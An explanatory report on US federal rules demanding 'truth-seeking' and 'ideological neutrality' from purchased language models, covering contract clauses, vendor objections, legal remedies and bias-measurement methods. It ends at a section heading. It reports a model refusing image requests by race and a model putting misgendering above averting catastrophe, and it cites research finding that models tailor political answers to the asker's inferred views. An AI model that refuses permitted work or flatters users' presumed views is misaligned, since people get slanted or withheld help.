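# Are "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" enforceable terms in federal AI contracts?

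## What do the executive order and the OMB memo require, and why?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. ("Woke" is a mostly hostile label for progressive views on race, sex and identity.) The order limits US federal agencies to buying large language models that meet two standards, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, together called the Unbiased AI Principles. On December 11, 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and purchasing, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explaining how agencies should apply the order. Agencies spent much of 2026 writing contract language to match.

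Buyers routinely set specifications, but it is unclear whether "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" work as contract terms. A vendor needs to know beforehand what would satisfy them, and an agency needs to be able to show that the vendor failed to meet them before it ends the contract and bills the vendor. If neither can do so, the terms mostly give discretion to whoever is in office.

### How models get a slant, and how agencies buy them

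A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model that answers prompts in ordinary language. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer changes the model's behaviour, often by paying people to rate its answers. The developer, or a company that builds the model into its own product, then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Filters may also block some outputs.

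A political slant can enter at any of these stages. Models pick up the biases of everyone who has posted a comment or edited a Wikipedia entry, according to *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star. Annotators and engineers also influence the answers. Removing a slant is difficult. Fabio Motoki, who studies chatbots' politics at the University of East Anglia, described three methods to Oremus (2025), in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*. Developers can restrict the training data, pay people to rate answers for neutrality, or write explicit instructions. All three methods have at times backfired and made models less useful or less accurate. Answers also vary from one run to the next because LLMs generate text with an element of randomness, according to Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim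 at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, so one bad answer is weak evidence about the product.

A federal purchase starts with a solicitation, in which an agency describes what it wants and what offers must contain. A contracting officer, the official with authority to award, change and end the contract, then chooses among the vendors' offers. Many contracts include options that let the agency extend them. When a vendor falls short, the contracting officer normally gives written notice and time to fix the failure, called a cure period. If the vendor doesn't fix it, the officer can end the contract. For commercial products, this is usually called termination for cause, though Vought's memo uses the term "for default". It requires a breach, normally of a material requirement, meaning a term important enough to justify refusing payment or ending the contract. An agency can also end most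 contracts for its own convenience, without alleging any failure, but it then owes the vendor for work done.

### What the order demands

Trump objects to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which the order describes as an ideology that displaces truth in favour of preferred outcomes. The order says that DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent race and sex, and discriminating on either ground. It also lists incorporating "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Unlike suppressing a fact, incorporating these concepts need not make an answer wrong, since a model could draw on research about unconscious bias and still be accurate.

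The list appears in the order's statement of purpose rather than in the definitions of the two principles, so on a strict reading it is not binding. But Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who helped officials define "woke AI", quoted it in City Journal as a description of what the federal government will refuse to buy.

The executive order bases its factual case on three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples concern images, but the order's binding part covers only language models.

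The order names no company, but the historical figures it describes match those produced by Google's Gemini image tool in February 2024, which Google took down and fixed. Google said the tool had overcompensated for systems that otherwise favoured lighter-skinned people. The Star reported that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the result "100% intentional". Google and Andreessen therefore disagree about intention even in the best-known case, and intention matters a good deal in the wording of the rule.

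Truth-seeking means LLMs must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

Ideological neutrality requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user's prompt called for those judgments or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

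Complaints tend to mix the two principles. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Senator Eric Schmitt read out one-word answers that his staff had just gotten from ChatGPT. One question was whether masks slow the spread of COVID-19, which is a factual matter and falls under truth-seeking. Another was whether schools should give children LGBTQ books, which is a question of values, so any fault in the answer would be a failure of neutrality. Truth-seeking also requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty, but several of the prompts allowed only yes or no.

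Section 4 softens these requirements by directing OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid over-prescription, and give vendors latitude in how they comply. Vendors may meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Agencies should not demand model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, where practicable. Every new LLM contract must still require compliance with both principles. If an agency terminates a contract for noncompliance after "a reasonable period to cure", the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the system. The order does not cap that cost or specify how long the cure period lasts.

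Vendors also cannot claim this latitude as a right under the order, because Section 5 has the usual disclaimer that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. A vendor who thinks an agency has set overly detailed requirements has to rely on the contract or some other law.

### The administration's case

The administration justifies these requirements as a customer deciding what to buy. According to the order, government should be "hesitant to regulate" what private AI models do, but it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) ties this to the integrity of the information and services that agencies give the public. The concern is reasonable, because agencies already use LLMs for work that a model would do badly if it distorted facts in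 any political direction. Hickok, a critic of the administration's record on AI, lists benefit delivery among these uses and notes reports that the Food and Drug Administration uses an LLM in reviewing clinical protocols.

Rufo says AI companies may choose any ideology they like, but the federal government will buy only neutral software. He also argues that some choice of values is inevitable, since every developer builds values into its rules for the model. That creates a problem for his side, because "neutral" then cannot mean value-free, and somebody has to decide which values count as neutral.

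The best outside defence avoids that problem by focusing on disclosure. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda". He reads it as only requiring developers to disclose any deliberate steering, and he rejected comparisons with Chinese censorship because the order neither compels nor forbids particular outputs. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, disliked the order's styling but told Oremus that "the actual text is pretty reasonable". Arnold's approval depended on officials sticking to sensible disclosures. OpenAI said it believed ChatGPT already complied.

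The claim to leave the private market alone is true as a matter of legal duty, but officials plainly hope to influence that market too. In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing transcript, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, described procurement as the power the executive branch has for dealing with slanted models. He called the repercussions for selling a model that fails the test "pretty harsh" and said that, with developers so eager for federal business, "we have a lot of leverage". This does not defeat the argument that the government is acting as a buyer, because large customers often shape what everyone else gets. The effect on the private market may also be smaller than Kratsios hopes, since a vendor could give agencies a separately configured version and leave its public product unchanged.

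The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that liked most of Trump's AI agenda, accepted that the order does not directly regulate how anyone builds or uses LLMs. It objected that neutrality and fairness, though worthy aims, "do not translate into concrete, easily enforced public policies".

### What the memo adds

Vought's answer to that problem was mostly paperwork. Agencies must obtain enough information to determine whether an LLM complies, and every solicitation has to request at least four things:

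- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, a summary document that often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for end users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox will do.

An agency may ask for more information if its planned use warrants it, and Vought suggests that public-facing uses might. It can ask for system prompts, especially any that tell the model how to handle information that is contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask what kinds of output the filters restrict, whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy any government other than the federal government. Agencies can request the results of vendors' own bias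 tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side. If the vendor is not the developer, they can ask what the vendor added.

Trump's order lists system prompts first among the documents a developer can use to disclose its ideological judgments, but Vought's memo doesn't require vendors to provide them. A vendor could hand over all four required items and reveal nothing about how its model handles abortion or immigration. Hickok similarly complains that vendors can answer in generalities on the cards, because Vought set no minimum level of detail. She also objects that user feedback goes to the vendor, which then judges its own product. That objection is fair for feedback from the public, but the memo separately requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations.

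Vought told agencies to identify the relevant disclosure requirements, both minimum and optional, as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". The stated purpose is to support termination for default where a vendor "refuses to take corrective action in identified cases of noncompliance". On this wording, someone must identify noncompliance and the vendor must refuse to correct it, so a biased answer alone is not enough. Decommissioning costs appear only in the order.

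The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the result as mainly a transparency regime that bans no particular model. Its client alert, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), warns that contractors who fail a material requirement could face contract termination, protests from rival bidders, suspension or debarment from federal contracting, and liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. The firm's reading seems right about how the memo works, but it slightly understates the order, since agencies must still decide whether each model complies and may buy only those that do.

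The requirements have wide exceptions. They do not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there. They also do not apply to models that agencies get under free, open-source licences, or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies need only apply the guidance to image and voice tools "where practicable", which is strange because two of Trump's three examples came from image tools.

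The requirement is weaker still for existing contracts, which agencies should amend "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before exercising an option to extend. Hickok calls this a massive loophole, because most of the big developers had already signed contracts. xAI's deal to supply its Grok model, for example, began in September 2025 and runs for 18 months.

Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. Implementation ran well past March. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, scheduled its AI contract language to take effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its guidance the same month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

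### Three kinds of duty

The order and the memo mix duties about how a developer builds a model, what the model outputs, and what the developer discloses. An agency would have to prove a breach of each kind of duty in a different way.

The order creates the development duty by telling agencies to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the principles and by banning developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments. Proof of a breach would have to come from training records, instructions to annotators, system prompts or internal messages. A partisan lean that a model absorbed from the internet, without anyone choosing it, does not breach the ban. Evidence may also be hard to get because agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators. These sellers may not know what the developer intended, and Vought concedes that what they can find out depends on the developer's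 willingness to help.

The output duty requires models to give truthful answers and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A false answer is false whether or not the developer intended it, and truth-seeking has no exception for disclosure, so a developer cannot comply by publishing a warning that its model gets history wrong. Read literally, this is the strictest of the duties, and every LLM on the market sometimes breaches it. That is presumably why there is an instruction to account for technical limitations, but neither the order nor the memo gives an acceptable error rate.

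With disclosure, proof is much easier. Either the vendor supplied the system card or it did not.

Neutrality is partly a disclosure requirement. Suppose a developer writes a system prompt telling its model to treat affirmative action as justified. If the prompt is secret, the developer has breached the rule against intentionally encoding partisan judgments, but that rule has an exception that applies if users can easily read the prompt. The order also describes neutrality as including a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". This gives Chilson's reading solid support, but a separate sentence prohibits manipulating responses in favour of dogmas and has no exception for disclosure. An agency could cite that sentence to reject the affirmative action model even if the prompt were public.

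"Readily accessible to the end user" is also ambiguous. The end user might be a civil servant or a member of the public using an agency's chatbot. Documents that a vendor sends to a contracting officer are not obviously accessible to either.

Vought's memo repeats both principles from Trump's order almost word for word. The one substantive change is that it shortens "ideological dogmas such as DEI" to "ideological dogmas". The memo never mentions DEI, and the word "woke" appears in it only in the order's title, as Axios noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

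An OMB memo cannot amend an executive order, so the order's original phrase still applies. Officials have given mixed signals about how much weight it carries. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told reporters on the day of the signing that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. But when Senator Jacky Rosen pressed Kratsios about antisemitic output from Grok, he agreed that such material was not truth-seeking or accurate either. Either way, an agency that copies the memo into its contracts gets a term that covers dogmas of any kind, while one that copies the order gets a term whose only named example comes from the left.

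## What do the contract clauses bind a vendor to, and who decides that it has failed?

The clause varies by federal agency. The General Services Administration (GSA) published two drafts in 2026 before settling on a final version. The Energy Department wrote its own clause in May, and the Pentagon gave its buyers templates in October. The texts differ on how much effort the vendor must make, what counts as neutral, who runs the tests and what happens if the vendor fails.

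### GSA's three versions

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to "make commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI systems followed the Unbiased AI Principles. GSA copied the neutrality wording from Trump's order, including the reference to DEI, but left out the exception for judgments that users ask for or can easily see, so a vendor that openly published a slanted system prompt would still have been in breach. Vendors also had to implement, on request, any AI directives OMB issued during the contract.

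Under that draft, GSA could test the deployed system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. It could suspend the system until the vendor fixed the problem, or terminate the contract for cause and charge the vendor decommissioning costs without limit. The vendor had no right to notice or a cure period.

The June draft gave vendors more procedural protection but held them to a stricter standard. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that GSA dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have to "ensure" compliance. GSA also removed the DEI example and listed ways a vendor might introduce ideology, such as its choice of training data or its system prompts. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the protections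 vendors gained. A vendor would owe decommissioning costs only if it failed to fix a problem after specific written notice, and GSA would have to explain its finding. The contracting officer would also write a cap on those costs into each contract.

GSA issued the final clause, 552.239-7001, at the end of September as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its procurement regulations that an agency can make before formal rulemaking. Purchasing staff could use the clause immediately and had to use it from October 19. GSA requires them to follow deviation text instead of the codified regulation (GSA, 2026), so the clause has full effect in contracts now, although rulemaking could still change it.

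GSA removed most of the neutrality duty, including the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The sentence Will quotes also omits the requirement to be "truthful". The duty to acknowledge uncertainty may be stricter than GSA intended. The words "must acknowledge uncertainty" come after the reasonable-efforts phrase and have their own "must", so a government lawyer could argue that this duty is absolute.

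GSA kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It also widened its power to suspend. The June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with the problem, while the final clause allows it "at any time". Vendors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. On request, they must also supply the methods they use to test compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA cut the list of those principles.

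Under these provisions, the government can test for ideological content, but the vendor no longer expressly promises to exclude it. The closest remaining promise is "objectivity", which applies to prompts seeking factual information or analysis. A model whose output is factually accurate but includes unsolicited political opinions could therefore fail a government test without the vendor clearly breaching the contract. An official who wanted to stop using the model could suspend it or terminate the contract for convenience instead of alleging a breach.

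The final clause also seems to fall short of Trump's order, which makes compliance with both principles a required term of every new LLM contract. An agency that buys through GSA may have to add its own neutrality term.

### The Energy Department's broader promise

In an acquisition letter of May 8, 2026, the Energy Department ordered its contracting officers to use a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles". The clause applies where AI is a predominant function of the purchase and extends to subcontractors at every tier. For now, the department has exempted its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

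The letter defines neutrality in two ways. Its opening pages repeat the order's ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments. In the clause that vendors sign, they promise that the system will not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. That promise applies regardless of intent, so a political lean that the model absorbed from the internet would breach it. Disclosing that lean is no defence, and the only exception is for a user who explicitly requests a particular perspective. The word "systematically" protects vendors from losing a contract over a single bad answer.

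"Viewpoint" is the most troublesome word. A model that accurately answers that vaccines do not cause autism disfavours a viewpoint. Read literally, the neutrality duty would forbid what the truth-seeking duty in the same clause requires. A court would probably read the two together, so that an accurate answer didn't count as favouritism. That reading works for vaccines but helps less on questions where experts disagree, such as the full cost of wind power.

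The accuracy duty is easier to apply. The vendor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, including benchmark tests and safeguards against fabricated content. It doesn't warrant that every output is true. If the government gives notice of "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies, the vendor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense.

The vendor must also run its own evaluations for ideological bias, including prompt pairs where feasible, and re-verify compliance every year. But the clause describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which seems to combine several drafts. It leaves unclear who writes the questions, and that could easily affect the result. The clause also lacks a numerical threshold. The letter directs contracting officers to include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds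 in their solicitations and award documents, so an officer could fill that gap by setting a sensible one.

Compliance is a material requirement and a condition of payment. If the government "reasonably determines" that the vendor has materially failed, it may issue a written notice, and the vendor must then carry out an acceptable corrective plan within a cure period. The clause leaves the length of that period to be specified. If the vendor still falls short, the government can withhold payment for affected deliverables, suspend particular functions, terminate, or record the failure in past-performance evaluations, which other agencies consult when choosing vendors. The clause does not mention decommissioning costs, although Trump's order directed agencies to charge vendors for them.

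| | GSA, March draft | GSA, June draft | GSA, final clause | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of effort | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Duty to "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" on factual answers | Reasonable processes for accuracy; duty to "ensure" neutral defaults |
| Neutrality | No manipulation for dogmas "such as" DEI; no intentional partisan judgments | Same, without the DEI example | No express duty | No systematic favour or disfavour towards any party, ideology or viewpoint |
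| Testing | By government, with benchmarks it may keep secret | By government, with disclosure if it takes adverse action | By government, on any factors it chooses | By vendor, on test suites of unclear authorship |
| Main remedies | Suspension until fixed; decommissioning costs with no cap | Suspension until fixed; after notice, decommissioning costs up to a cap set in each contract | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order | After notice and cure: withheld payment, partial suspension, bad performance record, termination |

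The Pentagon has no single equivalent clause. Harper describes three templates dated October 20: a form on which the office that needs the AI selects its transparency requirements, standard language for solicitations, and contract language for the statement of work. John Tenaglia, who directs Pentagon contracting policy, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but allowed each part of the department to adapt the wording to the purchase and its risk. A vendor selling a model to the Army could therefore have different obligations from one selling the same model to the Navy. HUD, the federal housing department, has issued a separate instruction for its own purchases.

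### What vendors asked for

The most detailed objections came in August, in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition, which represents companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, argued that no available LLM could meet an unqualified duty to be truthful because factual errors are an inherent limitation of the technology. It asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts", and GSA adopted a very similar one. The Coalition also asked GSA to standardise the cap on decommissioning costs, and GSA set it at 25% of the affected order.

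The Coalition complained that the neutrality terms "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" were subjective and untestable. It asked GSA to substitute objective criteria or cite an established evaluation framework. GSA dropped the neutrality duty instead. GSA was also under pressure to make the clause shorter and more commercial, so its decision doesn't prove that no workable test exists.

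Resellers and integrators don't control the training of the models they supply. A company that builds an agency chatbot on someone else's model controls the system prompt and the documents the chatbot consults. The Coalition warned that an integrator could meet every configuration requirement and still face liability because the underlying model had an ideological lean.

GSA's June draft let such a company show due diligence by either passing the clause's terms on to the developer or getting a written attestation from it. The Coalition said neither was feasible, because the large developers sell on standard terms and don't write attestations for individual customers. It proposed that GSA negotiate with the developers directly and publish a list of accepted companies. This seems the most practical of its suggestions, because GSA has bargaining power that a small reseller lacks.

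Palantir, whose software platform runs other companies' models, went further and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of another company's probabilistic system and argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule. Nvidia worried about the publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These publishers may have no relationship with the government and may never see its data, so they couldn't fulfil the terms that contractors had to pass on, and the rule would have shut their models out. Microsoft shared the concern about open models.

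Palantir wanted responsibility taken off the platform, and Nvidia wanted the same for the publisher. Each complaint is reasonable, but if GSA had fully granted both requests, nobody would have been responsible for how an open model behaved.

GSA still holds the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, responsible for implementing the clause, but now requires contractors to pass the terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Contractors must use "best efforts" in vetting those subcontractors and keep evidence that they did, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. They must report material violations within 72 hours, whereas the June draft required them to report any known non-adherence. A reseller that chose a reputable model, configured it carefully and kept good records would probably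 meet the reasonable-efforts standard, even if the model later gave some bad answers.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the principles, saying the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Her criticism also applies to the Energy Department, which still requires vendors to promise neutrality.

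### How a vendor could contest a finding

The contracting officer makes the initial decision on whether a vendor has failed, but a judge may make the final one. Under ordinary American contract law, a term is too indefinite to enforce if it gives a court no basis for deciding whether a breach occurred. Courts are reluctant to reach that conclusion, so they look for a workable meaning in the ordinary sense of the words, the rest of the contract, trade custom and the parties' conduct. They are familiar with "reasonable efforts" and can ask what a competent vendor would have done, but there is no comparable trade custom for recognising an ideological dogma.

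If a term still has two reasonable readings, courts generally favour the party that did not write it, which here is the vendor. In federal contracting, however, a bidder must ask about an obvious ambiguity before bidding, and it usually loses the benefit of this rule if it doesn't. After a summer of public comments about subjective wording, a vendor would struggle to argue that the ambiguity was hidden. A prudent vendor would ask in writing which tests the agency will use. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the vendor can file a bid protest against the terms of the solicitation before offers are due.

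The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 lets a vendor challenge a termination for cause by appealing to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or suing in the US Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The board or court considers the matter afresh, and the government must prove the termination was justified. In *Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987), a federal appeals court described default termination as a "drastic sanction" that requires solid evidence. An agency that relied on a secret benchmark would have to let the judge and the vendor's lawyers examine it, at least under a confidentiality order.

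If a vendor successfully challenges a termination for cause, it is normally treated as a termination for convenience. The vendor then recovers only payment for its work and certain costs, not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. Suspension under GSA's final clause is harder to challenge because the vendor has agreed that it can happen at any time. The vendor might argue that the agency acted in bad faith, but courts rarely accept that argument.

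The October 2026 reports by Will and Harper mention no cure notice, termination or bid protest under any of these terms. This is weak evidence that the terms have not been enforced, because agencies seldom publish cure notices and the GSA and Pentagon terms were only weeks old at the time.

### Does "material" create fraud liability?

The False Claims Act, which Crowell & Moring warned contractors about, applies only to material falsehoods. Under it, the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, can recover triple damages and penalties. Vought's memo labeled disclosure requirements "material", but the Energy Department applied that label to the principles themselves.

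In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot make a requirement material simply by calling it a condition of payment. Courts also consider whether a breach would have affected the decision to pay. If an agency knows about a violation and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. Agencies keep buying LLMs even though they know the models make factual mistakes, so ordinary errors would be weak grounds for a fraud case.

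Vague terms protect vendors less than they might hope. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a defendant knew its claim was false depends on what it actually believed, even when the rule was ambiguous, and not on a plausible reading it came up with afterwards. A vendor would therefore be at risk if internal messages showed that its engineers had deliberately tilted a model while its sales team told the agency the model was neutral.

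A vendor's main liability risk comes from specific factual statements, such as the test summaries and annual re-verification that the Energy clause requires. A vendor that invents those results faces a much greater risk than one whose honest tests missed a bias. GSA reduced the risk over neutrality by deleting the promise of neutrality, although a vendor that knowingly gave the agency false documents could still be liable.

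### A hypothetical: one disputed answer under a $2 million order

Suppose an agency places a one-year, $2 million order for a public chatbot and pays about $167,000 a month. The vendor built the chatbot on another company's model. When a user asks why electricity bills are rising, it cites gas prices and ageing power lines but doesn't mention state renewable-energy mandates. An official considers the answer slanted, though every statement in it is accurate.

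Under the Energy clause, that answer alone would not show a breach. The vendor promised to avoid systematic favouritism, so the contracting officer would need to find a pattern. Suppose she asks the model 40 questions about energy policy and decides that 30 of the answers present only one side. She sends the vendor written notice and allows 30 days to fix the problem. The vendor can't retrain the model, but it can rewrite the system prompt, add sources and rerun its tests at its own expense.

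If the officer still finds a material failure, she can withhold payment for the affected service, about $333,000 for two months. She could also move towards termination. The vendor could contest whether her finding was reasonable, perhaps by showing that the 40 questions were loaded. The clause has no separate charge for decommissioning, though the government could try to recover removal costs as ordinary damages.

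Under the GSA clause, the agency could suspend the chatbot the same afternoon, without first establishing a pattern. Charging the vendor for decommissioning would take longer, because the agency would first have to terminate the contract for cause. The general rules for commercial purchases have long required a cure notice before that step, except when delivery is late. The agency would then have to show that the vendor had not made reasonable efforts on factual answers. An accurate but one-sided answer would make a weak case, although the agency could argue that the vendor had neglected "objectivity".

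If the agency won and removing the chatbot cost $700,000, the vendor would owe $500,000, which is 25% of the order. If removal cost $120,000, the vendor would owe the full amount. If the agency lost, the vendor would owe nothing for decommissioning and would collect payment for its work. An agency that only wanted the chatbot gone would have little reason to take that risk, because it could leave the suspension in place and decline to renew the order.

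## Can truthfulness and political slant be measured well enough to prove a breach?

Researchers mostly find that popular LLMs lean left on political questions. To prove a breach, a contracting officer has to show that one model, set up the way her agency uses it, fell short of a standard its vendor accepted. That is harder than showing a general lean, because the size of the measured lean, and sometimes its direction, changes with how the tester asks the questions and who scores the answers.

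### Political questionnaires

The simplest way to measure political slant is to give the model a quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test asks whether the model agrees or disagrees with 62 statements, then scores the answers on two scales, economic left-right and libertarian-authoritarian. The test is cheap to run, and nobody has to judge the answers because the model picks from a fixed list.

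Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models and collected 30,990 responses. With the usual prompt, every model leaned left on all three. On the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide the parties, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans 70–77% of the time. The researchers added one line in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker instead claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%.

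Their explanation is that models take an unidentified asker for a researcher who wants a liberal answer. When asked which option the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Some of the asymmetry may reflect the scale, since a model that starts near 75% has more room to fall than to rise. Either way, the swing is a problem for a contract, because one sentence about the user can decide whether a model looks left-wing or right-wing. The Energy Department's clause covers default behaviour, which favours testing without stating the user's identity.

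*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a test of eight open models from Google and Alibaba on 300 versions of the Political Compass Test. Most models came out left-libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results significantly.

A fixed list also forces a choice that the model might otherwise decline to make, as Senator Schmitt's one-word questions did. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* quizzed seven chatbots and easily got around most of their guardrails against taking sides, except those of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. A quiz may therefore measure how easily a model can be pressed into taking sides. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) replaced abstract statements with real parliamentary votes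 and compared the models' choices with the parties'. That is a firmer measure, but a chatbot that explains benefits never has to vote, and a model that picks left-wing options on a ballot might still write a balanced answer to an open question.

### Prompt pairs

Testing with paired prompts is closer to real use. A tester might ask a model for one essay defending Republican healthcare policy and another defending Democratic healthcare policy, and a grader then checks whether the model helped equally with both.

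The best-known version is *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in each pair of responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, because the newer model treated the two sides more equally in humorous stories and persuasive writing.

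A developer that grades its competitors with its own model has a conflict of interest. Anthropic also ran Claude with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. It published the test so that others could rerun it, and regraded a sample with GPT-5. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

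Two graders can also agree because they share a bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

xAI used pairs differently. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it asked questions such as "Are conservatives more violent than liberals" and then swapped the two groups. A model judge scored the difference in sentiment as 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36, which looks much worse than its 96% on Anthropic's test, but xAI was looking for differences in tone and Anthropic for differences in help. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls the newer model "truth-seeking" and gives no political-bias score.

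Prompt pairs work badly when a question has no natural opposite. In the earlier hypothetical, the chatbot left renewable-energy mandates out of its answer about electricity bills, and no opposite request would expose that omission.

### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric lets a grader assess each answer separately. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers and penalised five faults:

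- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI's older o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal questions.

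This method can catch one-sided omissions and loaded language that a quiz would miss, but its results depend heavily on who writes the rubric. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so they would fail a contract that required a score of zero. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. That total includes responses to nonpolitical requests, such as recipes and coding, so the estimate doesn't show how often political answers are slanted. The evaluation also excluded web search, which an agency chatbot may well use.

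The two companies published these tests in October and November 2025, within four months of Trump's order. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Federal pressure probably affected the timing and publicity, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had reported political-bias assessments since February 2025, five months before the order. In April 2025, also before the order, Meta said on releasing Llama 4 that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to articulate both sides of contentious issues.

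### Asking people

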